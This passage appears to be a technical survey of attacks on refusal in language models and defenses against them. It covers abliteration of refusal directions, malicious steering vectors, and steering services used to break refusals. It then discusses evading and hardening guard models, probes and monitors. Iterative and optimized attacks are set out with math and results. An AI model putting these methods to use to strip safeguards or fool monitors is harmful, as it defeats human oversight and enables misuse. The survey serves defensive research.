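Removing the refusal direction undid 45% of the average increase in attack success in Qwen2.5 14B, but only about 13–15% in the other two models. Removing the learned direction brought attack success close to its original level in Llama and below it in both Qwen models. The vectors kept most of their intended effect, and refusals of harmless requests changed little.

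Li and Kasneci take this as evidence that the harmful part of a steering vector is separate from the useful part. The scores below the unsteered level suggest that the method does more than remove a harmful part. If that were all it did, we would expect the model to return to its original level of refusal, not exceed it.

Subtracting a component can in fact give a vector a push toward refusal that it didn't have before. Suppose v = (1, 0), where the second number measures the push toward refusal, so that v has none. If the learned direction is q = (0.6, −0.8), then q·v = 0.6 and

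v* = (1, 0) − 0.6·(0.6, −0.8) = (0.64, 0.48)

The corrected vector keeps 64% of its original component and now also pushes toward refusal. The method rewards such a push as long as it stays within the two limits. The correction is no less useful to an operator, but this weakens the claim that v originally contained one harmful component.

### Steering from outside

Operators sometimes use steering vectors, or the data to compute them, from outside suppliers. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a supplier could corrupt either one so that the vector covertly weakens refusal while still having its advertised effect.

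Some services also let customers steer a hosted model without seeing its weights, which gives them more control than someone who can only send text. Korznikov and colleagues used a public service from the interpretability company Goodfire to steer Llama 3.1 8B with a feature for brand identity, which a reviewer would probably consider harmless. At the service's default settings, the model complied with harmful requests. In one case, its response began with a refusal and then complied anyway.

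The researchers also took random vectors that had each made a model comply with one harmful request and combined them into a single vector that worked on many others. On average, this vector produced about four times as much harmful compliance as random ones. Building it required no knowledge of the weights or activations, only the ability to steer the model and read its answers. The result varied widely between models. Compliance in Falcon3 7B rose from 5.7% to 63.4%, but in Qwen2.5 32B the combined vector produced less compliance than random ones.

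A steering service can therefore give its customers some of the power that closed weights are supposed to deny them. The service can limit steering strength or check the answers with a separate guard. Allowing only harmless-sounding concepts is less promising, since the features' names were no guide to which ones would break refusal.

### What text can and can't reach

A user who can only send text has much less control over activations than someone who can steer them, but can still influence every activation because the model computes them all from the text. Adversarial suffixes can lower the projection onto the refusal direction, and indirect wording can lower a guard model's projection onto its harmfulness direction.

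Someone who steers a model can add any vector at any layer without changing the text. A user has to find words that the earlier layers turn into the desired activations. Changing the words also moves the activations along many directions at once, and some of these changes may work against the attack. Steering may also be able to produce some activations that no text can.

For a text-based attack on a guard, it isn't even enough to find words that get the verdict "safe". Let x(t) be the guard's activation for a text t, and suppose the guard flags t when w·x(t) > b. A steering experiment can show that, for a harmful text t and some direction r,

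w·(x(t) − a r) ≤ b

so that subtracting a multiple of r flips the verdict. An attacker instead needs a different text t′ that meets three conditions:

- The guard passes it, so w·x(t′) ≤ b.
- It still asks for what the attacker wants.
- The model behind the guard answers it.

The steering experiment doesn't test any of these. A guard could be very easy to steer along r and still be hard to fool, if no rewording of a harmful request moves its activations far enough in that direction. A guard that is hard to steer along r may still fail on reworded requests because they move its activations along other directions.

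### When a steerable guard is also an attackable one

An outsider can't edit the activations of a guard that the defender hosts. When Karne steered Qwen3Guard, or Xu and colleagues steered a judge, they used access an ordinary attacker wouldn't have. Their results show that the verdicts are sensitive to certain directions, but they don't show that an attack is available. The sensitivity becomes a practical problem in two situations.

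In the first case, ordinary text produces the same kind of shift as steering. Qwen3Guard is the clearest example. Rewording requests shifted its harmfulness projection further than some of the steering steps that changed many of its verdicts, so the model is sensitive to shifts of a size that text can produce. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, steering moved the judge's scores much further than the matching text cues did.

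In this first situation, the text experiment establishes the weakness. If indirect wording gets harmful requests past a guard, the guard has a problem even if nobody has ever steered it. Steering helps explain the failure and can suggest which wordings to test next. Reporting both results, with the shifts in the same units, is much more informative than reporting only a flip rate from steering.

Hosting a guard also limits access to its activations, but attackers can still learn about them from a public copy of the model. Many guards, including Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, are open-weight. An attacker can study a private copy and then send only text to the defender's system. Both copies give the same input the same score, so what the attacker learns from one applies to the other unless the defender has retrained the guard or changed its instructions or threshold.

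In the second situation, the defender builds the guard from an altered model. The attacker doesn't need access to the running system, because the change is already in the weights. A crude edit should be easy to notice. If someone removed the whole direction that the guard reads, every text would get nearly the same score, and a short test with known harmful texts would show this. An edit that affected only some topics would be harder to find.

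A defender might also choose an abliterated model on purpose, because a judge that refuses to read harmful text can't score it. Removing the refusal direction often leaves the model's representation of harmfulness in place, so the judge may still recognize harmful answers. But Arditi and colleagues' edited models scored lower on TruthfulQA, which suggests that the edit can affect some judgments close to the topics a safety judge has to assess. The defender would need to test the judge on its actual task, since general ability scores would probably not reveal such a change.

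Activation probes are exposed in a way that separate guards aren't, because they read the activations of the model that the operator is steering. If an operator adds a r at the layer where a probe w reads, the probe's score becomes

w·x′ = w·x + a(w·r)

If w and r have a cosine of −0.1 and the step has a length of 10, every score falls by 1, so a request that scored 3.5 against a threshold of 3 now scores 2.5 and passes. The attacker did nothing to cause this, and the operator may have added the step only to get JSON output. The steering studies measured models' answers, not probe scores, so they don't show how often this would happen. A separate guard that reads only the text of the request would return the same verdict as before.

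## Can refusal be trained to survive the loss of a direction?

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control what others do to them, so any protection against abliteration has to be built into the weights before release. Researchers have built such defenses by changing how a model phrases its refusals, training it to refuse while the direction is missing, planting misleading signals, and weakening the signal that attackers use to find the direction. Most defenses stop the simplest attack, but many fail when the attacker adapts, and some only seem to work because they damage the model.

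A useful test recomputes the refusal direction on the defended model, since a real attacker would do so. The original weights also have to stay private because, as Truong (2026) notes in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, someone who has them can edit them instead of the defended weights. This applies to every defense that starts from a finished model, so experiments on public models such as Llama 3 8B show how well a method works but don't protect those models.

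### Longer refusals

Ordinary refusals are short and tend to start the same way, which may be why one direction has so much influence over them. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tried to spread the signal out by training models on longer refusals. They had GPT-4o write responses to 4,289 harmful requests. Each response gives a neutral overview of the topic, refuses explicitly, then explains the ethical reasons. They mixed these with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers, and fine-tuned three small chat models on the combined data.

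They then attacked each model with directions computed from its own activations. They tried every layer and several token positions and kept the direction that removed the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent. The table shows results on 550 harmful questions.

| Model | Refusals after abliteration, original | Refusals after abliteration, longer refusals | Coherent answers after abliteration, longer refusals |
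|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% |

The fine-tuning alone lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 1 point. Abliteration then lowered Llama 2's score by another 4.6 points and the smallest Qwen model's by 5.2. This second drop doesn't matter to the defender, because it affects only someone who attacks the model.

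Abu Shairah and colleagues think that longer refusals spread the refusal signal over more dimensions. Another possible explanation is that the attacker computes the direction too early. The attacker uses the activation just before the model's answer, but a model trained this way starts with an overview of the topic, so that activation may not yet reflect a decision to refuse. If so, an attacker could do better by computing the direction from later tokens. The varied refusal openings that Labunets tested might also work partly for this reason. Abu Shairah and colleagues tried only one kind of attack, so we can't distinguish between these explanations from their results.

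### Training with the direction missing

A more direct approach is to attack the model during training and teach it to refuse anyway. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) introduced such a method, ReFAT, which works as follows:

1. Compute the difference-in-means direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless training requests.
2. Ablate it on about half of the harmful training examples, and train the model to refuse them all.
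3. Train on ordinary requests as well, so that the model stays helpful.
4. Recompute the direction every four training steps, because it moves as the weights change.

A later method, DeepRefusal, ablates the direction at random layers and tokens during training. It also trains the model to refuse even after its answer has started to comply.

At each step, latent adversarial training searches for the change to the model's hidden activations that would do the most harm, without targeting a particular direction, then trains the model to behave well despite that change. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that this concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama 2 7B. They paired harmful and harmless requests and measured how the activations differed within each pair. The two main axes explained about 74% of the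 variation in these differences after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the original model.

The training didn't make refusal harder to remove either. After the researchers ablated each model's own refusal direction, the latent-trained model refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original refused 20.4%, a difference within the margin of error. A third version, trained against changes to its input embeddings, refused 38.1%. The latent-trained model's direction was also the most effective against all three versions, so the training may have made the refusal direction easier to estimate.

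### Building backup directions

ReFAT and DeepRefusal prepare a model to lose one direction at a time. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to give it several independent ways to refuse, so that it still refuses when some of them fail. They train the model in ten rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Use gradient descent to find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, as Wollschläger and colleagues did.
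2. Add it to the list of directions from earlier rounds, and ablate the whole list at every layer and token. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the list, each activation becomes x′ = x − QQᵀx.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests under this ablation, while keeping its original predictions on harmless requests without it.

Because the model can't use any direction on the list, it has to learn another way to refuse. In Llama 3 8B, ablating all ten directions together raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. This robustness comes from ablating the directions cumulatively during training. When Coalson and Hong instead ablated only the latest direction in each training round, ablating all ten together raised attack success to 97%.

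The model probably didn't end up with ten separate refusal directions, though. Only five of the ten made it refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests when added, and the last five barely appeared in its activations on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have taught the model nonlinear ways to refuse. The ten-direction test is also easy, since training had prepared the model to lose exactly those directions.

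### Decoys

Other defenses leave the model's behavior alone and try to mislead the attacker's estimate. Truong's method, AMRA, moves the refusal signal to random directions. Let y be what a matrix writes to the residual stream, r the refusal direction and z a random vector, which Truong calls an alias. In its simplest form, the edit changes the output to

y′ = y − r(r·y) + z(r·y)

The output's component along r now lies along z instead. AMRA then corrects the matrices that read the residual stream so that they respond to the new activations roughly as they did to the old ones.

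In Truong's tests, AMRA raised Gemma 2 9B's refusal score after abliteration from −16.0 to −1.3, where a negative score means that the attack at least partly worked. But the defense cut the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 56% to 34%. Llama 3 8B lost only 1.4 points on the same mathematics test, and its refusal score after the attack rose from 5.7 to 7.8. That gain is hard to interpret because Truong's attack on Llama was probably too weak to test the defense. The undefended model still scored well above zero after the attack, whereas Arditi and colleagues had cut refusals in the same model to 1%.

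Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, add a false signal instead of moving the real one. Their method, DDO, rewrites a few neurons that contribute little to the model. Each one measures the projection p of its input onto the refusal direction and writes

s β p² σ(βp) u

where u is a decoy direction perpendicular to r, s and β are positive constants, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The output is close to zero when p is very negative and grows with p² when p is large, so harmful requests produce a much larger decoy signal than harmless ones. The difference in means then points mostly along u, and the attacker removes the decoy instead of the refusal direction.

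Muhamed and colleagues prove a bound on how far the attacker's directions can overlap with refusal. For a single direction d, computed from a difference in means Δ, it comes down to

|r·d| = |r·Δ| / ‖Δ‖

A stronger decoy makes Δ longer and its overlap with r smaller, but a small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. Suppose harmful activations have components of 4 along r and 40 along u, while harmless ones have 0 along both. The attacker's direction is then about (0.1, 0.995), which has a cosine of 0.1 with r. A harmful activation has a projection of 40.2 onto this direction, so ablation subtracts 0.1 × 40.2, or about 4, from the component along r, which removes the whole refusal signal along with the decoy.

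This may help explain why random decoy directions worked badly, reducing attack success on Llama 3 8B only from 85% to 72%. Muhamed and colleagues therefore simulate the attack on the defended model and adjust the decoys until ablation changes its predictions as little as possible. They also optimize the decoys to preserve refusals and ordinary answers, and to make the model refuse from the first token. With all of these objectives, attack success fell to 1.8%, and it was at most 8% in five other model families. The optimization takes about two minutes on one GPU.

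The researchers also tried other ways to edit the weights. When they rotated the refusal direction, attacks succeeded 68% of the time once the attacker recomputed it. AMRA also moves the signal from one direction to another, so it may be similarly vulnerable, although it spreads its aliases over many layers.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

Defenses that stop the usual attack can fail against a slightly different one. Muhamed and colleagues compared several defenses on Llama 3 8B, using released versions of the trained models. Two of these, Circuit Breakers and RepBend, fine-tune a model to change how it represents harmful requests. The table shows attack success under ordinary ablation and under Heretic, a tool that removes refusal by automatically searching for an effective edit to the weights. The last column shows how many harmless but harmful-looking requests each model answered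 before any attack.

| Defense | Ordinary ablation | Heretic | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.8% | 82.3% | 20.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 91.6% |

ReFAT stops nearly all the ordinary attacks but gives almost no protection against Heretic. The latent-trained model resists ordinary ablation partly by refusing almost everything that looks harmful.

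In a harder test, the attacker removed a direction, recomputed the difference in means on the altered model, and removed that direction too, continuing for eight rounds. Attack success peaked at 58% against RepBend, 60% against ReFAT, 65% against a version of DDO with more varied decoys, and 75% against Circuit Breakers. The ReFAT figure is misleadingly low because the model's conversation quality score fell from 7.4 out of 10 to 2.5 after the first round, and broken answers rarely count as successful attacks.

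An attacker can also optimize a direction instead of averaging activations. Coalson and Hong tried both on Llama 3 8B. Against DeepRefusal, attack success was 16% with the difference-in-means direction and 37.5% with an optimized one. Against their own fail-closed model, it was 0% and 17%. Removing all ten training directions from the fail-closed model gave only 1%, which suggests that an optimized search can find a direction the training missed. When the attacker could write the opening of the fail-closed model's answer, attack success was 84–88%.

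Across four models and both kinds of direction, fail-closed training still had the lowest average attack success rate, at 2.5%. Training against changes to the input embeddings came second, at 5.5%, even though it doesn't use a refusal direction. But it also made the two Llama models refuse about 80% of harmless requests that look harmful, so some of its resistance probably comes from refusing more requests of every kind.

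The two studies report different results for latent adversarial training on Llama 3 8B. Ordinary ablation succeeded 51.5% of the time in Coalson and Hong's tests, compared with 6.8% in those by Muhamed and colleagues. The two teams probably tested different versions of the model, since Coalson and Hong's also answered many more harmless requests. So the training method alone is a poor guide to how well a particular defended model will resist ablation.

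### Making harmful and harmless activations overlap

If the attack depends on a difference between two averages, a defender can try to make that difference disappear. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, proposed training a model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction. Let p be an activation's projection onto the difference-in-means direction, U a set of harmful requests and S a set of harmless ones. The separability at a layer is

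d = (mean_U(p) − mean_S(p))² / (var_U(p) + var_S(p))

For example, if the means are 4 and 0 and both variances are 1, then d = 16/2 = 8. If training moves the means to 1 and 0 and raises both variances to 2, d falls to 1/4. Shrinking the activations alone doesn't lower d, because it reduces the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

Each training step starts with 128 random requests of each kind. The method picks the 64 harmful and 64 harmless ones that are easiest to tell apart, recomputes the direction from them, and trains a small set of added weights to reduce this loss:

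L = λ_d · d/d₀ + λ_r R + λ_c C + λ_p P

The λ values set the weight of each term:

- d/d₀ is the separability at the most separable layers, divided by its value before training. Lowering it weakens the signal available to the attacker.
- R is the loss on the original model's refusals of harmful requests, and keeps them likely.
- C is the same loss on its answers to harmless requests, and keeps the model helpful.
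- P trains the model to refuse even when its answer has already opened with a compliant phrase.

The last three terms stop the model from lowering d by losing the ability to recognize harmful requests or to answer at all, so it has to keep refusing in a way that doesn't depend on the direction the attacker removes.

About half of the protection comes from these behavioral terms, that is, from ordinary training on the model's own refusals and answers. Brugere and colleagues scored harm from 0 to 1 under five attacks on Qwen2.5 7B, and the undefended model averaged 0.50. Training without the separability term or the selection of separable requests reduced the average to 0.26. The full method reduced it to 0.06, so reducing separability also helps a lot.

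### The INSEP benchmark

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defenses against five attacks, using eight models from six families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights: ordinary difference-in-means ablation, a variant that removes the direction but adds an offset, one that removes several local directions, and Heretic. In the fifth, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer.

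Their composite score is

(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B. Harm is the average over the five attacks. Coherence is the share of well-formed answers, directness is the share of answers that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. ART, like ReFAT, trains the model to refuse after ablation. RR (representation rerouting) is another name for Circuit Breakers. Booster is a defense against harmful fine-tuning.

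| Defense | Composite | Harm, ordinary ablation | Harm, Heretic | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | .864 | .052 | .171 | 1.000 |
| ART | .607 | .160 | .598 | .978 |
| Booster | .551 | .432 | .770 | .986 |
| Latent adversarial training | .517 | .608 | .862 | .865 |
| None | .471 | .801 | .847 | .990 |
| RR | .459 | .797 | .909 | .990 |
| AMRA | .416 | .041 | .048 | .538 |
| ReFAT | .291 | .734 | .847 | .987 |

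AMRA has the lowest harm in both columns, but its composite score is below the undefended model's. A harm classifier gives a low score to any answer that doesn't help with the request, including gibberish, and only 53.8% of the AMRA model's answers were coherent. The model had an average harm of 0.063 and a directness of 0.527, and it kept 85% of the original MMLU accuracy, so its composite is roughly 0.937 × 0.527 × 0.85 = 0.42.

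The same trade-off appears in the other models. On Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, AMRA left nearly all answers coherent, but harm under ordinary ablation was still 0.30 and 0.43. On the other five models that Brugere and colleagues could test, harm fell below 0.1, but only 19–66% of answers were coherent. In Truong's own results, AMRA also weakened the attack most on the model whose abilities it damaged most.

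INSEP averaged .799 across all eight models, followed by RR at .563 and ART at .556. The undefended models averaged .469. When the researchers counted only the most harmful attack on each model, INSEP's average fell to .741, and ART came second at .403. INSEP was weakest on Mistral 7B, where harm under ordinary ablation was still .32.

Brugere and colleagues had to rebuild ReFAT, ART and AMRA from their papers because no code was available, so the low scores of some rivals are less informative than they look. ReFAT's .291 is weak evidence about the original method. The rebuilt version refused about 4% of harmless requests and hardly reduced harm, whereas the released ReFAT model that Muhamed and colleagues tested refused about 40% of harmless requests that look harmful and nearly always resisted ordinary ablation. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because they couldn't reliably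 reproduce its results.

RR's score probably reflects its settings more than the idea behind it. RR, the Circuit Breakers method, did very well on Llama 3 8B, but with its published settings it had almost no effect on Qwen2.5 7B. When Brugere and colleagues searched for better settings, RR's composite score rose from .459 to .763. The search gave five of the defenses the same number of attempts, and none of INSEP's rivals reached the score INSEP got with its default settings, so tuning alone doesn't explain INSEP's lead on this model.

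INSEP had other advantages, because its developers also ran the benchmark. They chose its training data partly by how well INSEP resisted the same attacks on Llama 3.2 1B, and the attackers' requests largely overlapped with that data. The overlap doesn't seem to explain the result, though. When an attack on Llama 3.2 1B used separate requests, harm was 0.03 with INSEP and 0.49 without it. The benchmark doesn't include longer refusals, fail-closed training or DDO, which came out after Brugere and colleagues ran their tests.

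Harmful fine-tuning is a larger gap. Anyone who can edit a model's weights can also retrain it, but the ranking excludes this attack because it didn't distinguish between defenses. After a short fine-tuning run on Llama 3.2 1B, harm was between 0.705 and 0.790 for all seven defenses and 0.727 for the undefended model. Resistance to abliteration therefore doesn't protect a model from an attacker willing to spend somewhat more effort on fine-tuning.

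Brugere and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who optimizes a new direction on the defended model. This matters because Coalson and Hong found that optimized directions worked against defenses that had fully resisted difference-in-means ablation. By default, INSEP protects only the last token of the prompt. On Llama 3.2 1B, an attacker who could choose among the last five token positions raised the highest harm score to 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training on all five positions lowered the defended model's highest score to 0.13.

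### Can a probe still read a model that resists ablation?

Making harmful and harmless requests overlap along a direction may also prevent a probe that uses that direction from telling them apart. Latent Guard could fail this way because it labels a request by its projection onto a difference in means. If INSEP removes that difference at the layer and token Latent Guard uses, the monitor should do no better than guessing. This is an inference, since Brugere and colleagues didn't test Latent Guard or any other deployed monitor, but they did measure how well several classifiers could still separate the two kinds of request.

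At layer 8 of Llama 3.2 1B, AUROC along the difference-in-means direction fell from 0.997 before INSEP training to 0.488 afterward, which is about chance. But it stayed at 0.999 along a direction computed with the formula Ermellino and colleagues used for their safety probe, which adjusts the difference in means for variation within each class. A linear probe can therefore still separate the classes after training, even though the difference-in-means direction no longer does.

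In the undefended model, ablating the difference-in-means direction weakened refusal more than ablating the direction that best separates harmful from harmless requests, with harm scores of 0.54 and 0.40. In the INSEP model, neither ablation raised the harm score above 0.04. So a developer may be able to make refusal hard to remove while keeping harmful requests easy to detect, as long as the probe that detects them uses a different direction from the one the attacker estimates.

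Other defenses may not create this conflict. DDO makes harmful requests produce a large decoy signal, which could make them easier for a probe to detect. But the decoy depends on the refusal direction, so wording that lowers a request's projection onto that direction would probably weaken the decoy too.

The 0.999 also doesn't show how well an existing probe would work without retraining, because Brugere and colleagues fitted each classifier to the defended model. The harmless requests were easy to tell from the harmful ones, since they were ordinary instructions on very different topics. The direction already separated the two groups at the first layer of the original model, before much processing, and the researchers conclude that it tracks the content of the prompt rather than refusal. A probe that relies on this direction might therefore do badly on indirectly worded harmful requests,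 which Karne's probes often missed even in a model without this defense.

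## What makes guards, judges and monitors harder to overturn?

Training a model to keep refusing doesn't protect the classifiers around it. No training can make a guard model, judge or probe immune to every change in its activations, because a large enough step along its readout direction always flips the verdict. A more realistic aim is to keep verdicts stable under changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording, and to add other safeguards that catch what one classifier misses.

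### Training a guard to treat paraphrases alike

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied guards that label a model's answers. One guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 out of 1, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

Their training method needs no human labels. A small language model paraphrases each answer and discards any paraphrase that changes the meaning. The guard scores the remaining n paraphrases, the method combines these scores p₁, …, p_n into one target p̂, and training reduces

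L = (|p₁ − p̂| + … + |p_n − p̂|) / n

The loss is zero when every paraphrase gets the target score.

Using the mean score across paraphrases as the target pushed scores toward "safe", which made verdicts more stable but less accurate. Pinneri and Louizos therefore choose the target based on how the scores are skewed. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is low, for example the 25th percentile. If a few score much less safe, the target is high, for example the 75th percentile. Otherwise, the target is slightly below the middle.

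The table shows results for six guards. The flip rate is the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase gets a different label, and accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels.

| Guard model | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
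| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

On average, the flip rate fell from 36% to 15% and accuracy rose by 1.6 points. But these flip rates give equal weight to three groups of answers: those the guard originally rated confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe. Before training, 36–75% of the confidently unsafe answers flipped, compared with fewer than 1% of the confidently safe ones. If most answers are confidently safe, the overall flip rate is far lower than the rates in the table.

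A stable guard can still be inaccurate. ShieldGemma 2B had the lowest flip rate after training, but it was right only 49% of the time on a two-label benchmark. Because the training target comes from the guard's own scores, training can also make a wrong verdict more stable. Suppose a guard flags one of five paraphrases of a harmful answer and passes the other four. Whichever percentile the method uses, the target is a passing score, so the guard learns to pass all five. Karne's retraining on matched rewrites avoids this problem because it uses labels.

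The improvement only partly carried over to unfamiliar styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. In the larger Llama Guard and Granite Guardian models, fewer confidently unsafe answers flipped after training. But flips among confidently safe answers rose from 6.5% to 10.0% in Llama Guard and from 18.9% to 26.9% in Granite Guardian, so the trained guards probably raised more false alarms on these styles.

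A linear readout w gives two paraphrases with activations x and x′ the same score only if w·(x − x′) = 0. Consistency training therefore reduces w's overlap with the directions in which rewording moves activations. This could help a guard like Qwen3Guard, whose verdicts depend heavily on how bluntly a request is worded.

### What a formal guarantee covers

Testing can only show how a guard handles the texts someone has tried. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for mathematical guarantees instead. Verifying a whole transformer is too hard, so they verify only its last step, where the guard computes σ(w·x + b) from the final activation x and flags the text if the result exceeds a threshold. The logistic function σ always rises with its input, so the lowest score in a region is at the point where w·x + b is lowest. If the region is a box in which each coordinate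 xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, that lowest value is

z_min = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b

If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, the guard flags every point in the box. If not, the box contains a "safety hole", a point in the supposedly harmful region that the guard would pass.

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and drew boxes around the activations of 10,000 toxic texts in each. In every configuration they tried, the classifier labeled part of the boxed region non-toxic.

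This is weaker evidence of a flaw than it sounds, because a box in thousands of dimensions is mostly empty. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the readout's weights are all 1/64 in size, which gives it length 1. Among 10,000 texts, the extremes of each coordinate are about 3.9 from its mean. The worst corner of the box combines the worst extreme of every coordinate, so its readout is 4,096 × 3.9/64, or about 250, below the mean. The readouts of actual texts have a standard deviation of only 1, so no text comes anywhere near that corner. The researchers rotated the boxes to fit the data more tightly and tried a separate box for each cluster, but such boxes can still have corners far from any text. The researchers also can't turn a hole back into a text, so they can't show that anyone could reach it.

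Their second method fits a mixture of normal distributions to the same activations. If a component has mean μ and covariance Σ, then w·x + b is normal with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw, which gives the exact probability that the guard flags a point drawn from that component. Certified coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT at the threshold that best balanced recall against false positives. BERT reached 100% with a threshold low enough to catch every harmful text in the evaluation set, but lowering the threshold can add false positives.

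Neither kind of certificate covers every harmful text. The regions come from known examples, and a new text can fall outside them. A single box for the Llama classifier contained only 23% of the harmful texts that Kezins and colleagues held out. The proof also begins at the final activation, so it doesn't constrain how the rest of the model maps a text to that point. A certificate applies more directly to edits of the final activation, because no edit that stays inside a certified region can flip the verdict, although a long enough step leaves the region.

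### Combining several signals

A linear probe has the same weak direction for every input. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) combines a linear signal with non-linear ones. Its monitor is a random forest, which averages the votes of many small decision trees. The forest takes two kinds of input from the protected model: the projection of the last token's activation onto the refusal direction at each layer, and harmfulness scores from support vector machines, which are classifiers whose boundaries can be curved.

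The table shows attack success on requests for malicious code, then on prompts that try to override the model's instructions.

| Monitor | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91%, 50% | 9%, 43% | 24%, 50% |
| Refusal direction only | 89%, 52% | 5%, 44% | 21%, 54% |
| Non-linear signals only | 33%, 46% | 2%, 20% | 26%, 37% |
| Direction and linear signals | 61%, 43% | 7%, 18% | 8%, 29% |
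| AlignTree | 4%, 41% | 5%, 18% | 10%, 40% |

The refusal direction alone hardly helps, which makes sense because an attack that gets past a model's refusals has probably already lowered the projection onto that direction. Adding other signals helps much more, and they don't always have to be non-linear, since the linear version did better on Gemma.

Like simpler probes, AlignTree takes little compute to run. With Llama, it took 34 seconds to process 100 of the instruction-overriding prompts, while five other defenses took 54–383 seconds. It rarely led to refusals of harmless questions, but those questions came from tests of everyday reasoning and science, so they are a weak check on false positives.

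Curved boundaries have a weakness of their own. The support vector machines in AlignTree compute

f(x) = Σ cᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

where the xᵢ are training examples. If someone pushes x far enough from all of them, every exponential approaches zero and f(x) approaches b, whatever the text. A large step in almost any direction would therefore give every text the same score, and an attacker who could edit activations wouldn't need to find a special direction. Text may never produce activations that extreme.

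*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) applies logical rules to several features instead. A small network reads the model's activations and detects 23 features, such as making a threat or discussing taxation. One rule flags a tax scam when both features appear in a conversation. Operators can see which features triggered a rule, and they can change the rule without retraining the detector.

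On nine kinds of misuse in Mistral 7B, GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 and almost no false positives on related but harmless conversations. A classifier trained on whole categories of misuse had an AUROC of 0.97 and a false positive rate of 7%. GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the model's 31.8 milliseconds per token. However, GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, which may have made detection easier. On two collections of ordinary conversations, GAVEL's false positive rate was 8.8% and 0.8%. A rate of 8.8% would be far too high for a busy service. By comparison, the Anthropic system with a probe flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

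Rules that require several features also give an attacker more ways to avoid an alarm, because suppressing any one of the features is enough. Suppose two feature detectors each have a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, with independent errors. Requiring both to fire lowers the false positive rate to 0.25% but also lowers recall to about 90%. Raising an alarm when either fires increases recall to 99.75% and the false positive rate to 9.75%. Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that suppressing a feature would be hard, because a scam that relies on threats stops working if the model stops making them. That holds only if the detector reads the activations that produce the threats, and the researchers leave attacks on the features to future work.

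### When does a second monitor help?

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful inputs, and the system flags an input if either monitor does. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of harmful inputs. If they miss exactly the same inputs, the joint miss rate is still 20% and the second monitor adds nothing. In general, if the miss rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between misses is ρ, then

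joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In this example it is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often LLM judges miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both, but 5.2% did, a correlation of 0.43. Together, the two judges were about as effective as 1.3 independent ones (0.105^1.3 ≈ 0.052). Using judges from different companies barely helped.

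Combining a judge with a set of fixed rules worked much better. The rules, 174 text patterns, missed 13.4% of the actions alone. Together with one of the judges, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Steering the protected model does not affect the rules, just as it does not affect a separate guard.

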